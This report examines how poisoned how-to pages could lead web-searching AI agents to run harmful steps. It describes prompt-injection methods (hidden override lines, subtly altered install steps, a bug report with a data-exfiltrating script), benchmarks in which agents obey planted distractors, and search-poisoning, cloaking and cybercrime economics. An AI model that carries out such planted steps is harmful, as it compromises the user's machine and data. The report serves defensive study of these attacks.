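# Poisoned how-to pages and AI agents that search the web before acting

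## How agents use how-to pages

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that acts on the model's output by running commands, editing files or filling in forms. Many agents can also search the web, and they often do so to find instructions for a task. The agent finds a tutorial, installation guide, forum answer, help article or README (the text file that introduces a piece of software and explains how to set it up), then carries out the steps. In this report, a how-to page is any web page that gives steps to follow, and a search-using agent is one that searches the web, reads what it finds and then acts on it.

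When an agent follows a how-to page, whoever wrote the page gains some influence over what happens on the user's computer. Criminals have long gained the same influence over people through search poisoning. They get harmful pages to rank in the results for ordinary queries, such as the name of a popular program, and wait for somebody to follow the download instructions. Agents that search the web can now find such pages too, and they may run a command with nobody watching.

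It is hard to estimate how many agents read how-to pages. Ahn, Cammany and Sridhar (2026), in *WebCode*, report a surge in code-related queries over the previous year, with a large jump at the end of 2025, but their text doesn't quantify the growth. They work for Exa, which sells search to makers of coding agents, so they have a commercial interest in reporting that demand is rising. They write that search matters for new, niche or complex tasks, where the model's memory fails, because documentation and changelogs keep changing. Agents therefore tend to search when they have the least knowledge to check the answer against.

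### One task, from error to command

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to get an old photo-gallery website running again. The build fails with an error from an image library, and few web pages mention the error code.

The model only produces text. The harness, the software around the model, does everything else. It runs the model's tools, grants permissions and controls what text reaches the model. When the build fails, the harness copies the error message into the model's context, the running text from which the model produces its next output. The model then requests a web search for the error code. This is a long-tail query, meaning a rare, specific search that few pages answer.

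The harness sends the query to a search API, a service that programs query directly. The search tool in Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, returns titles and addresses but no page text, according to Anthropic's documentation. Anthropic's *Web search tool* describes a tool for outside developers that also returns the date of the site's last update and a block of content for each result. The basic version loads every result into the model's context, while newer versions let the model first write a program to filter the results. OpenAI's *Web search* documents a similar tool with a setting for how much result text the model receives. All of these tools give the model little information for judging a publisher.

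Next, the model picks a search result and requests the page through a fetch tool. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* returns the page's full text. It opens only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation, such as those in the user's messages or earlier results, which makes it harder for an attacker to send private data out inside an invented address. The rule doesn't block a poisoned guide found through search, because the search results have already put its address in the conversation.

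When Claude Code fetches a web page, the main model sends an address and a question, a separate model call reads the page, and for most pages the main model receives only the answer. Anthropic warns that the answer can omit anything the question did not cover. This presumably helps against some attacks but not others. If the question is about how to repair something, the answer may leave out a stray command in the page footer, but it will probably include a bad step from the repair instructions. It may also omit a reader comment warning that the step is malicious.

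The model now plans to update the library, change a setting and rebuild. It requests each command in turn, and the harness either runs it or doesn't. Terminal sessions in Claude Code start in "auto mode", where a classifier (a model that sorts requests into allowed and refused) answers most permission prompts for the user. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, relies more on a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what commands can touch. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* (as of May 2026), network access is off by default for commands on the user's machine, so a command that downloads a package needs approval. The user can delegate approvals to a reviewer agent, which checks for risks such as data theft, probing for credentials and destructive actions. After each command, the harness returns the output to the model, and if the build still fails, the model searches again with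 a new query.

Codex also limits where its search results come from. By default it searches a cache, an index of web pages that OpenAI maintains, and fetches live pages only if the user turns that on or gives the agent full access to the machine. *Indexed Web Search* (2026), *Indexed Web Search* (2026)

 describes a third mode, added in June 2026, which searches live but opens only pages that OpenAI's servers approve. In its own offices the company permits only the cache, as OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* shows. A cache narrows the opening for attackers without closing it, because a page that was already harmful when the crawler collected it is harmful in the cache too. OpenAI tells users to treat cached results as untrusted.

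### Override instructions and altered steps

In indirect prompt injection, someone plants text in material that an AI system reads, to try to make the system obey them. According to *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026), AI applications are vulnerable to this because they put the developer's instructions and other people's text into one natural-language context, with no reliable mechanism to keep the two apart.

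Planted text can take two forms. One is the override instruction, which has nothing to do with the agent's task. For example, the developer's agent might find a guide to the image-library error where the author has added a line at the bottom, in white letters on a white background, telling any AI system to drop its current job and write a limerick about otters. Anyone who sees the line knows that it doesn't belong.

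A second version of the guide leaves out the otters and lists four steps: clear the cache, update the library, set the project's time zone to Reykjavik, and rebuild. The time zone has nothing to do with the error, but the other steps are correct, so the build succeeds and the gallery then stamps its photos with Icelandic time. The third step is an altered step, which in a real attack would do harm, and it is written as an ordinary part of the guide the agent was looking for.

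*The Devil is in the Context* (2026), a taxonomy of prompt injections, has a category for injections that leave the agent's sequence of actions alone and change only a detail, such as a recipient or an amount. In an installation guide, the detail might be one package name. In *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, Bagmar and Saraf (2026) built their tests from such edits, using setup documents with a slightly wrong package name, an untrusted download source or a version with known security holes.

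OpenAI's example of prompt injection in *Agent internet access* is closer to an altered step than to an override. A user asks Codex to fix a bug from a public report. The report includes a short script, with a request to run it and post the output. The script sends the developer's latest commit message to a stranger's server. OpenAI calls these "hidden instructions", though they are in plain view and requests to run something are common in bug reports.

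Overrides are much easier to count than altered steps, and this skews the evidence. Khodayari and colleagues found that 99% of the injections in their web survey were direct attempts to override the task. However, they located candidates by searching for 3,963 known phrases, mostly variations on a demand to ignore earlier instructions. An altered step has no reason to contain any of these phrases, so the survey doesn't measure how common altered steps are.

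### Why "treat web text as data" fails for guides

The standard advice for agents is to treat text from the web as data and never as instructions. *INFUSE* (2026), a prompt-injection benchmark, includes a defence that applies this advice literally. After every tool result, the harness adds a reminder that the model should ignore any instructions in the output above.

An agent summarising a news article can generally ignore any instructions in it, but an agent that looks up how to repair a build opens the page to get instructions. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide for engineers, notes that retrieving material has little value unless it influences the answer. Instructions from strangers also usually aren't hostile. *AgentDyn* (2026) gives the example of a checkout page that asks the visitor to log in first, and criticises earlier benchmarks for containing so few helpful instructions.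 A defence can score well on such benchmarks by ignoring every instruction in the retrieved text.

How much the agent needs from the page depends on the request. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts requests into those that specify the action and all its details, those that name the action but leave some details to outside text, and those that leave the action itself to outside text. "Change my address to this one" is the first kind, and "pay the bill in this file" is the second. "Fix this error" is close to the third when the agent looks for a guide, and a harmful step in that guide no longer needs to look like an injected instruction.

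In *No More, No Less*, Mavali, Pape and colleagues (2026) measured how well agents use the information a task needs while ignoring instructions it doesn't require. They took 89 command-line tasks, removed a necessary piece of information from each request and put it somewhere the agent would naturally come across it, such as a code comment. They placed a distractor beside it, a plausible instruction that the task did not require. They scored each model on two rates. Cue utilisation, U, is how often the model solved the task after seeing the needed information, counting only tasks it could solve with the full request. Distraction resistance, R, is how often it left the distractor alone after seeing it. The overall score is U × R, so an agent does badly if it either follows everything it comes across or ignores it all.

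OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the highest cue utilisation, 85%, but resisted only 27% of distractors, for a combined score of 23%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 had a cue utilisation of 77% and resisted 94% of distractors, for a score of 72%. Both companies have since released newer models, so the size of the gap matters more than the ranking. The two models were about equally good at the underlying tasks, but their scores for telling useful instructions from useless ones differed threefold.

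Mavali and colleagues then added six defences against prompt injection. All six reduced how often agents carried out distractors, but mostly by suppressing the useful information as well. On GPT-5.4 mini, a defence that sanitises tool output cut distractor execution from 65% to 3% and task completion from 36% to 1%. One defence, Task Shield, reduced distractor execution to 7% on that model while keeping task completion at 33%, but it did not achieve both on the two other models they tested.

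These distractors were harmless and deliberately unnecessary. A well-made altered step should be harder to reject, as two of the paper's side experiments suggest. The open-weight model MiniMax-M2.7 resisted 88% of distractors unrelated to the task but only 50% of those closely fitted to it. Placing a useful cue beside the distractor raised the obedience rate by 9 to 19 percentage points. In a poisoned guide, the altered step both fits the task and sits beside useful instructions. *You Told Me to Do It* (2026) argues similarly that because an agent reads a README during installation, any instruction in it looks relevant to the job.

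*On Task, Off Track* (2026) gives a more careful rule, under which untrusted content may supply guidance for the task but cannot authorise a departure from it. This rule handles the otter example but not the Reykjavik one, where the user asked for the error to be fixed and the step is presented as part of the fix. To reject that step, the agent has to know something about image libraries, who wrote the page, or what other guides recommend. Designs in which the agent settles its plan before reading anything avoid this problem only when the agent can make the plan without the guide.

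### The chain an attack must complete

A harmful how-to page does nothing by existing. Six things have to happen before its author profits, and different evidence bears on each.

| Link | What has to happen | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Indexed and ranked | A search service includes the page and places it high for queries that agents send | Web crawls, studies of search results, the history of search poisoning against people |
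| Retrieved | The page comes up for the agent's query and the model opens it or receives its text | Tool documentation, experiments with real or simulated search |
| Believed | The model takes the harmful step into its plan | Experiments that show agents doctored pages |
| Acted on | The model requests the harmful command or form entry | The same experiments, where they let the agent run to the end |
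| Not blocked | The harness, and the user if anyone asks them, lets the action through | Harness documentation, experiments that change the harness and keep the model |
| Worth something | The attacker gains more than the campaign cost | Criminal prices and revenues, case reports |

Evidence about one step of an attack doesn't show that the whole attack works. A crawl like the one by Khodayari and colleagues shows that planted text is on the web, but not whether any of it ranks for a query an agent would send. Product documentation describes what a harness should block by default, not what it blocks when a user has turned off permission prompts. The harness matters a great deal. When Bagmar and Saraf kept the same model and changed only the harness, one attack went from being caught in all ten runs to being caught in nine out of thirty.

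An attacker's profit from a poisoned page depends on how often agents retrieve it as well as how often they follow it. Suppose N agent runs send a relevant query, a share q of them retrieve the page, and a share s of those carry out the harmful step. If each success is worth v to the attacker and the campaign costs c, the expected profit is N × q × s × v − c. An experiment that gives the agent a doctored page sets q to 1, so its reported attack success rate estimates only s. If s were one half and q were one in ten thousand (invented figures), the attacker would average one success per 20,000 relevant runs. Whether that would be profitable depends on N, v and c.

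q also tends to fall as N rises, because established sites already hold the top results for popular queries. A single new page might rank first for the photo gallery's obscure error code, but months might pass before an agent searches for it.

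## Measurements of search poisoning and malicious ads

Most measurements of search poisoning come from crawls. Researchers send a list of queries to a search engine every day, open the results automatically and count the harmful ones. The longest crawls ran between 2010 and 2014 and covered searches for drugs, luxury goods and trending news. None of them covered installation guides, so they don't measure the retrieval rate q for agents. They show how much of a results page attackers have controlled, how long they kept it, and what removed them.

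### From hacked site to doorway page

Black-hat SEO means raising a page's search rank by methods that search engines forbid. In *Juice*, Wang, Savage and Voelker (2013) analyzed a network of hacked websites used for this, which they called GR after a prefix in its code. They contacted about 40 owners of hacked sites before one sent them a copy of the planted code.

1. The attacker breaks into an ordinary website and installs an SEO kit, the program that does the rest.
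2. When a search engine's crawler visits, the kit serves it a page of text and pictures about volcanoes, scraped together from other search results, with links to other hacked sites in the network.
3. The search engine indexes the page. It treats links from other sites as a sign of quality, so the hacked sites raise each other's rank.
4. Someone searches for "volcano" and clicks on the result.
5. The kit detects that the visitor came from a search page and redirects them to a scam, such as fake antivirus software.

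The hacked site has become a doorway page, a page meant to rank in search results and send visitors elsewhere. Cloaking means showing the crawler one page and the visitor another. Anyone who types the address directly gets the original site, so owners who check their own pages see nothing wrong.

*Cloak and Dagger* (Wang, Savage and Voelker, 2011) lists four clues that a cloaking server can use to tell visitors apart: whether the visitor has been there before, the name the browser or crawler sends, the referrer (the address of the page the visitor clicked from), and the visitor's IP address. *Search + Seizure* (Wang, Der and colleagues, 2014) describes a later scheme, used by sellers of counterfeit goods, that doesn't need these clues. The server often sends everyone the same page, and a script in the visitor's browser then covers the whole window with a shop. A crawler that doesn't run the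 script gets only the keywords. To detect this, a search engine has to load each page in a full browser, which takes a lot of computing power at scale.

Attackers can also buy ready-made cloaking software. Invernizzi, Thomas and colleagues (*Cloak of Visibility*, 2016) obtained ten packages discussed on underground forums. One subscription list held 54,166 IP addresses, mostly those of search-engine crawlers. Another covered more than 51 million addresses, including those of 30 security companies and all of MIT. Some packages also checked the order of a visitor's actions before showing the real page.

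### How much of a results page attackers held

The largest shares come from drug searches. Leontiadis, Moore and Christin (2011), in *Measuring and Analyzing Search-Redirection Attacks in the Illicit Online Prescription Drug Trade*, tracked hacked sites that forwarded visitors to unlicensed pharmacies. They extended the work in *A Nearly Four-Year Longitudinal Study of Search-Engine Poisoning* (2014), which drew on more than five million search results. The table gives the Google figures from these two crawls and three others.

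| Crawl | Period | Queries and depth | Share poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leontiadis and colleagues, 2011 | April 2010 to February 2011 | 218 drug queries daily, top 64 results | 32% of distinct addresses in the first six months |
| Wang and colleagues, 2011 | March to August 2011 | Trending terms every four hours and 230 drug terms daily, top 100 | About 1.1% for trending terms (to early May), 9.4% for drugs |
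| Leontiadis and colleagues, 2014 | November 2010 to September 2013 | Samples of the same drug queries, top 32 at most | 38.8% on average, from 8.7% to 61.7% by day |
| Wang and colleagues, 2014 | November 2013 to July 2014 | 100 terms for each of 16 brands or product types, top 100 | Worst day between 1.3% and 42%, depending on the brand |
| Invernizzi and colleagues, 2016 | Published 2016 | High-risk terms such as luxury goods and weight-loss products, top 100 | 11.7% |

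The drug figures differ by a factor of three or four, probably in large part because the studies used different queries. Leontiadis and colleagues started from one query that returned many hacked sites, then collected the search phrases that attackers had stuffed into those sites. They checked that these phrases covered the online drug trade, but attackers had chosen all of them as targets. Wang and colleagues took their terms from pharmacies advertised in spam and added autocomplete suggestions. In their list, cloaked pages made up 61% of the results for "viagra 50mg canada" but only 7% for the median term.

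About a third of the 218 drug queries were plain requests for information, such as the side effects of Prozac. Leontiadis and colleagues found that hacked redirects dominated the results for those too. They also tracked 600 terms for other goods, including software, but broke down the results only for drugs, so there is no comparable figure for software downloads, the closest match in these crawls to an installation guide.

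Security companies sometimes report instead the share of searches that return anything malicious. *Explaining poisoned SERP* (Rijo, 2026) cites a figure from the security firm Websense, which found malicious links in the top 100 results for 22.4% of the Google searches it tracked from June 2010. A search counts if even one of those 100 results is malicious, so well under 1% of all the results could have been malicious.

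The evidence is mixed on whether the long-tail queries that agents often send return more poisoned results. Wang and colleagues found 3.5 times as many cloaked Google results for autocomplete suggestions as for the popular searches that generated them. They attribute this to weaker competition, since fewer sites try to rank for a suggestion than for the popular search on the same topic. However, Leontiadis and colleagues found that hacked redirects were about equally common for rare and popular drug queries. Attackers may have already targeted drug searches so heavily that rare queries offered no extra advantage.

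A poisoned page's position in the search results also matters, because an agent may open only the first few. For trending terms, Wang and colleagues found 4.7 times as many cloaked pages in positions 91 to 100 as in the first ten, probably because attackers had little time to build rank. For drug terms, which stay the same from month to month, cloaked pages appeared evenly across all positions. Searches for how to install a long-established program are presumably more like the drug terms, because an attacker can work on a page's rank for months.

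### How long poisoned pages lasted, and who ran them

A poisoned listing often disappears within days, while the hacked site behind it can stay in use for months. Wang and colleagues repeated their searches and found that nearly 40% of cloaked results for trending terms had left Google's top 100 within a day, against 20% of all results. About a third were still there after a week. Drug listings lasted longer, and only 30% were gone after two days. More than 80% of cloaked pages were still cloaking after seven days, so a page's disappearance from the results did not mean that anyone had repaired it.

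The drug crawls found longer lifetimes because they followed whole sites rather than single listings. In the 2011 data, the median hacked site redirected visitors from search results for 47 days. University sites (.edu) lasted longest among the main domain types, with a median of 113 days. They made up only 6% of hacked sites but 35% of the total impact, which Leontiadis and colleagues calculated by giving more weight to higher search positions. Attackers were exploiting these sites' reputation, which is a problem for any defence that trusts a page because of its domain.

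The median time to clean up an infected site fell from around 30 days in 2010 to around 15 by late 2013. Attackers responded by hacking more sites. Over the same period, Leontiadis and colleagues found that the number of infected sites per 100 search results rose from about one to nearly four, then fell somewhat. Some infections lasted far longer than the median, with 17% surviving for at least six months and 8% for more than a year.

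A few operators accounted for much of the activity. GR controlled fewer than a thousand hacked sites at a time, yet Wang and colleagues judge that it was the main source of poisoned trending results on Google between April and June 2011. It could raise rankings for thousands of search terms within 24 hours. In the luxury-goods crawl, Wang and colleagues attributed 58% of 2.7 million poisoned results to 52 campaigns. A campaign's size did not reliably predict its success. One campaign kept its place in the results for Beats headphones with 95 doorway sites, while a rival used 926.

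The drug trade also depended on traffic brokers, sites that collect visitors from hacked pages and forward them to shops. Leontiadis and colleagues reported that only seven hosting networks supported more than ten brokers a day, and they saw this as a promising place to intervene. When one of the American networks apparently shut its brokers down in 2013, some moved to a Dutch network.

### What demotion, warning labels and seizures did

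Google's changes to its search engine produced no lasting drop in redirecting results. In February 2011 it began demoting low-quality pages in its ranking. Leontiadis and colleagues measured a 2.3% drop in redirecting results over the following month, but the share rose by 15.5% between April and June. From October 2011 to March 2012, Google gradually stopped telling websites what query a visitor had typed, which the redirecting code had relied on, but redirects still increased by 9.9%. Google had announced this change well in advance for the sake of legitimate sites, which also gave attackers time to adapt.

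Redirects declined in 2013, after Firefox, Safari and Chrome had switched to encrypted search, which hid the query from the sites people visited. Leontiadis and colleagues consider the switch a plausible cause but don't claim to have shown it. They also checked whether attackers had moved to methods their crawler couldn't detect, but hidden infections reached at most 7% of results in 2013, too few to explain a fall of roughly 20 percentage points.

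Demoting search results seems to work when it is nearly complete. Wang and colleagues estimated sales at counterfeit shops by placing test orders and watching how fast the order numbers rose. In December 2013 one large campaign lost most of its places in Google's top 100, its orders slowed, and its shops then stopped processing purchases. The researchers couldn't tell whether Google had demoted the pages or the operators had stopped promoting them. Another campaign almost vanished from the top ten in March 2014 but kept hundreds of places in the top 100, and its orders held steady.

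Google labelled only 2.5% of the poisoned results for luxury goods as possibly hacked, even though most of the doorways were hacked sites. It usually labelled a site's front page and not the inner pages that redirected visitors. Where Wang and colleagues could date the label, the doorway had been active for 13 to 32 days on average before being labelled. In the drug crawl, Leontiadis and colleagues found that 95% of the hacked sites were on none of the three blacklists they checked.

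Courts acted against the shops because many of the doorways belonged to innocent third parties. Lawyers for the brands seized almost 40,000 domains between February 2012 and July 2014, but only 290 of the 7,484 shops in Wang and colleagues' crawl lost their domains, typically after about two months in business. In 187 of those cases, the campaign pointed its doorways at a replacement shop, on average within one or two weeks. The doorways kept their search rank, so the campaign lost only a cheap domain name.

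Losing its best customers hurt GR more than any action against its network did. It had made its money from fake antivirus software, and after that market collapsed in 2011, its operator tried other scams. Wang and colleagues never saw GR return to its earlier level of activity.

### Malicious ads

Malvertising is the use of paid advertisements to lead people to malware or fraud. It spares the attacker the work of getting a page to rank high in search results. The attacker buys an ad, shows the advertising company's scanner a harmless page and sends everyone else to the malicious one. The attacker can also change the page after the ad passes inspection.

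Invernizzi and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, measured cloaking by loading the same pages through 11 browser set-ups, from a simple bot to a phone on a mobile network, and comparing what each one received. Among Google ads for high-risk terms, 4.9% cloaked against Google's crawler, compared with 11.7% of ordinary results for such terms. In testing, their classifier wrongly flagged 0.9% of harmless pages. If it erred as often on the ads, false alarms would make up nearly a fifth of the 4.9%. The rate across all ads is presumably lower, because the researchers chose terms that scammers were known to target. Some of the cloaked ads sold dubious diet supplements, so the 4.9% doesn't measure how many ads spread malware.

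More recent evidence on ads comes from warnings and individual cases. The FBI warned in December 2022 that criminals were buying search ads on domains that resembled those of real businesses. Rijo reports that in May 2025 the security firm ReliaQuest described sponsored links that sent employees looking for their company's payroll site to a fake login page. The thieves then changed where the employees' wages were paid. These cases show that the method still works, but not what fraction of ads are malicious. An agent that operates a browser can encounter such ads as a person would, while one that uses a search API sees them only if the service includes them.

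### Operations in 2025 and 2026

Recent operations have become more like poisoned how-to pages, because many of them target people who want to install software. In the largest one Rijo describes, a group called Black Cat pushed fake installers for Chrome and the text editor Notepad++ to the top of Microsoft's Bing. China's national cyber-emergency centre and the security firm ThreatBook attributed to the group about 277,800 computers compromised in China over two weeks in December 2025, or almost 20,000 a day.

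In May 2026 Microsoft described a campaign that used fake download sites for hardware utilities such as CrystalDiskInfo and HWMonitor. Microsoft had identified more than 150 of these domains since March. Each offered an archive containing the genuine tool and a malicious file that the tool loads when it starts. The user gets a working program, much as the developer in the earlier photo-gallery example gets a working build.

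Neither report gives the share of search results that the attackers held, so we can't tell from them whether poisoning is more or less common than in 2013. They are evidence that search engines have not solved the problem, particularly for popular software, where established sites should be hardest to displace.

### What the crawls miss

A crawl records the results a search engine returns but not who clicks on them, so visitor numbers have to come from other sources. *deSEO* (John, Yu and colleagues, 2011) examined one attack that was spread over more than 5,000 domains and drew more than 81,000 visits, but visit counts don't show how many visitors were infected or bought something. Revenue is even harder to observe from outside, and researchers have had to infer it from order numbers and leaked records.

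Crawls also miss many poisoned pages. Wang and colleagues could check this for one counterfeit handbag shop because it had left its visitor statistics public. The statistics listed 174 doorway domains that had sent the shop customers, and the crawl had found 83 of them. The crawl used only 100 search terms per brand, so it could miss campaigns aimed at rarer phrases. Crawls would probably miss a larger share of the pages aimed at long-tail queries about software errors, since nobody can list those queries in advance.

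Cloaking hides further pages from measurement. The crawler in *Cloak and Dagger* did not run scripts, so it couldn't directly follow redirects that depended on them, but it caught many by comparing the page with the search engine's excerpt. Leontiadis and colleagues later submitted their unclassified drug results to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus products, and it flagged 19.5% of them as malicious.

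For agents, the most serious gap is in detecting pages that don't cloak. These crawlers mainly check for a redirect, or for a difference between what a crawler and a person receive. A guide with an altered step can show everyone the same text and redirect no one, so all of the detectors described here would probably classify it as an ordinary web page.

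## What search poisoning costs and earns

A criminal who gets a harmful page to the top of the search results still has to make money from the visitors. Researchers know a lot about how this worked around 2010, because two rival Russian pharmacy businesses hacked each other and their account books leaked. Other researchers placed test orders to trace the payments, or collected prices from criminal forums. Nearly all of this evidence dates from 2007 to 2016, so it's a better guide to how the business works than to today's prices.

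### How criminals divide the work

Early spammers ran the whole business themselves, including the warehouse. Thomas, Huang and colleagues (2015) describe in *Framing Dependencies Introduced by Underground Commoditization* how specialists later took over separate parts of it. One party supplies visitors, another provides the shop or the malware, and a third turns the result into cash.

Counterfeit goods were usually sold through affiliate programmes. The programme ran the shop, took payments and shipped the goods. Independent affiliates brought in customers through search poisoning or spam, and typically earned 30–40% of each sale. The programme paid only for sales, so its operators didn't have to guess which advertising would work. If a programme closed, its affiliates could send their visitors to another one.

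Malware had a similar market, called pay-per-install. Caballero, Grier and colleagues, in *Measuring Pay-per-Install* (2011), infiltrated four of these services with software that imitated an infected computer and collected whatever the service sent it. A typical sale worked like this:

1. A client pays the service and hands over a malicious program.
2. An affiliate infects computers with the service's downloader, for example by bundling it with a harmless program. The downloader carries the affiliate's ID.
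3. The downloader fetches the client's program, runs it and reports the ID to the service.
4. The service pays the affiliate for that installation.

Clients paid $100–180 per thousand installations in the most sought-after countries, usually the US and UK, and $7–8 in the cheapest, mostly in Asia. Of the 20 most common malware families at the time, 12 bought installations this way. *Investigating Commercial Pay-Per-Install and the Distribution of Unwanted Software* (2016) examined a legal or semi-legal version of the market, where makers of ad injectors and similar programs paid $0.10–1.50 per installation. It estimated that these commercial pay-per-install networks drove over 60 million download attempts a week, nearly three times as many as malware did.

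Someone who poisons searches for popular software therefore doesn't need their own malware, but selling installations pays badly. At 2011 prices for Asia, installations on the 277,800 computers that the Black Cat group infected in China in December 2025 would have sold for about $2,000. Prices may have changed a lot since then, but the group presumably had a more profitable use for the computers.

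Other supplies were cheap too. Thomas and colleagues list English articles written around chosen keywords at $2–4 each, and a server that infected visitors' computers through security flaws in their browsers at $50 a day. These are asking prices, which can mislead. For example, most sellers of solved CAPTCHAs (the puzzles websites use to block bots) charged $1–2 per thousand, while others asked more than $20.

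### The pharmacy accounts

*PharmaLeaks* (McCoy, Pitsillidis and colleagues, 2012) analysed the leaked records of three affiliate programmes, GlavMed, SpamIt and RX-Promotion, which together sold over $185 million of drugs. The researchers had placed their own orders with all three during the period the records cover, and found every order in the databases, which is good evidence that the records are genuine.

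GlavMed is the closest match to search poisoning, because its affiliates advertised mainly through search engines. From January 2007 to April 2010, it billed about 700,000 orders worth $81 million, an average of $115 each. Repeat orders brought in 27% of its revenue, so evidently many customers were satisfied.

Across the three programmes, the top 10% of affiliates brought in 75–90% of revenue. The highest earner made about $4.6 million through web advertising, but the median GlavMed affiliate made $292 a year. The accounts record commissions but not what affiliates spent on hacked sites or links, so many affiliates may have lost money.

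RX-Promotion's monthly balance sheets show where the rest of the money went. From March to September 2010 it took in $7.8 million:

| Item | Share of revenue |
|---|---|
| Commissions to affiliates | 38.1% |
| Drugs and shipping | 17.6% |
| Payment processing | 13.2% |
| Domain names | 1.5% |
| Servers and hosting | 0.8% |
| Staff, fines, marketing and other costs | about 12% |
| Profit | 16.3% |

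The programme spent about 25 times as much on attracting customers as on domain names. GlavMed and SpamIt spent even less on domains, 0.8% of revenue, and their net revenue was 10–20%, according to their owner's chat logs. Their domain spending rose and fell with sales, presumably because more advertising got more domains blacklisted. Domains cost so little that a programme can treat losing one as a routine expense, which helps explain why seizing domains did so little to the counterfeit shops.

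The accounts can also be used to check Wang and colleagues' method of estimating counterfeit sales from order numbers. The pharmacies' actual turnover was 8–35% below the method's estimate, because some customers abandon their orders and some payments fail. Estimates for the luxury-goods trade may be too high for the same reason.

Programmes varied widely in size. *Folex* (2013) analysed the leaked records of one that sold herbal supplements and replica goods, and found sales of just over $6 million in more than two years.

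### When an attack pays

Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, argues that defenders against ordinary cybercrime shouldn't try to stop every attack that is technically possible. Criminals who want money have limited gains and real costs, so they need attacks that are profitable on average and work on a large scale. For search poisoning, the earlier profit formula gives this condition for making money:

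n × s × v > a + r

Here n is the number of visits to the harmful pages, which was N × q in the earlier formula. As before, s is the share of visitors who complete the harmful step, and v is what each success is worth to the attacker, now after fees and refunds. The right-hand side splits the campaign cost c into a, the cost of ranking or advertising the pages, and r, the cost of replacing pages and domains that defenders take down.

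Fake antivirus software is a good example because researchers have figures for most of the terms. The program warns people that their computer is infected and sells them a useless subscription for $60–80. According to Thomas and colleagues, 2.2% of the people who saw the warnings paid. Suppose a seller buys 1,000 American installations for $180, the top price, and all of them display the warning. Here n counts infected computers rather than page visits, because the price of an installation already covers attracting people and infecting their computers.

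At $60 each, 22 buyers pay $1,320. Banks charged risky merchants 10–20% in fees, and fake antivirus sellers refunded 3–8.5% of sales to keep complaints down. At the highest rates for both, the seller keeps $42.90 per buyer, or $944 in total. No figure for the cost of replacing domains is available for this trade, so this example uses RX-Promotion's 1.5% of revenue, or $20. That leaves $924 before staff and software costs.

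| Change to the example | Profit per 1,000 installations |
|---|---|
| None | $744 |
| Replacing domains costs twice as much | $724 |
| Installations cost twice as much | $564 |
| Half as many victims pay, or each is worth half as much | $272 |
| The bank withholds every payment | −$200 |

The seller's profit depends mostly on the share of victims who pay and the value of each one, and very little on the cost of replacing domains. The seller still breaks even if only about 0.47% of victims pay, roughly a fifth of the measured rate. This margin is probably overstated. If the seller instead paid affiliates 40% of sales, as some pharmacies did, attracting victims would cost $528 and profit would fall to $396.

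Halving s has the same effect in the formula as halving v, but the two require different defences. Defenders have to protect or warn victims one by one to lower s, whereas a bank can reduce v to zero for all of them by closing one account.

### Why rare victims are hard to exploit

The fake antivirus seller could afford to show the warning to everyone because each extra warning cost about 18 cents. When an attack takes human effort, the attacker spends most of it on people who will never pay. *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) treats these people as the attacker's false positives.

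Suppose an attacker makes a net gain G from attacking a viable target and loses the cost of the attempt, C, on anyone else. If a share d of the population is viable, attacking everyone is profitable only if d > C / (G + C). If 1% of people are viable, the net gain from a success must be more than 99 times the cost of a failure.

When viable victims are rarer than that, the attacker has to pick targets using imperfect clues, such as where people live or work. The attacker starts with the most promising people, stops when the next group would cost more than it brings in, and so leaves alone viable victims who look like everyone else. In one of Herley's examples, a success gains nine times what a failure costs. The attacker then does best by attacking 82% of viable people when 10% of the population is viable, but only 34% of them when 1% is. A tenfold drop in viable people therefore reduces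 the number of victims 24-fold.

An attacker can lose money even when each victim is very valuable. If one success covers the cost of 1,000 failures and one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, there is a 37% chance of finding no victim in the first 1,000 attempts. At $20 an attempt, the attacker would then have lost $20,000 without knowing whether to blame bad luck or a bad plan. Better clues would help, but learning to recognise viable victims takes many examples, which are hardest to get when such victims are rare.

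This is Herley's explanation for the scam emails. Sending them costs almost nothing, but each reply starts a long correspondence. Mentioning Nigeria puts off sceptical people, who would have wasted the scammer's time. Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* objects that Herley has no data on which emails succeed. Perhaps unsuccessful beginners send most of the emails that mention Nigeria, while fewer, better emails earn the money. The criticism is fair, but the break-even arithmetic doesn't depend on Herley's explanation.

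Search poisoning avoids part of the problem because people reveal what they want when they type a query. Someone who searches for their employer's payroll site probably has a login. The pharmacy accounts fit this idea, since drugs for acute and chronic illnesses made up 15% of GlavMed's orders but only 7.6% of those at SpamIt, whose affiliates used email. McCoy and colleagues suggest that search advertisers could target narrower groups of customers.

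An attacker's costs also depend on how they get traffic. Once a page ranks in search results, an extra visitor who takes no action adds almost no cost. An attacker who buys search ads usually pays for every click, even the useless ones. If a click cost $2 (an invented price) and 1% of visitors were viable, each viable visitor would have to bring in at least $200 on average to cover the ads.

But rare queries bring in fewer people, and each may need its own page. In another of Herley's examples, splitting the same victims into 20 groups that each need a separate attack reduces the share worth attacking from 34% to 2%. Rare, valuable victims are therefore worth pursuing through search mainly when their queries identify them and the attacker can make new pages cheaply.

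### Payment as a bottleneck

When a customer pays by card, their bank sends the money through a network such as Visa to the acquiring bank, which handles the seller's account. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues traced this route for goods advertised in spam. They collected nearly a billion spam links over three months in 2010 and placed more than 100 orders. The 76 orders with usable payment records led to only 13 acquiring banks. Three banks handled over 95% of the trade, weighted by spam volume.

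The study covers spam, but its findings probably apply to search too. The researchers also ordered from the standard shops that GlavMed and RX-Promotion promoted on their own forums, and those payments went to the same bank as payments to their spam-advertised shops.

Levchenko and colleagues argue that banks were the weak point because they were hard to replace. Domains cost as little as $1 in bulk, and hosting from providers that ignored complaints started at $30 a month. A new merchant account took days or weeks of checks, and the researchers found no intermediary that could supply one in less than five days. Intermediaries also held back part of the seller's money.

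In May 2010, after a complaint from Visa, an Icelandic bank closed the accounts that processed RX-Promotion's sales of controlled drugs. The programme had no replacement until August, when it got accounts at banks in Azerbaijan, and it lost money in at least one month during the gap.

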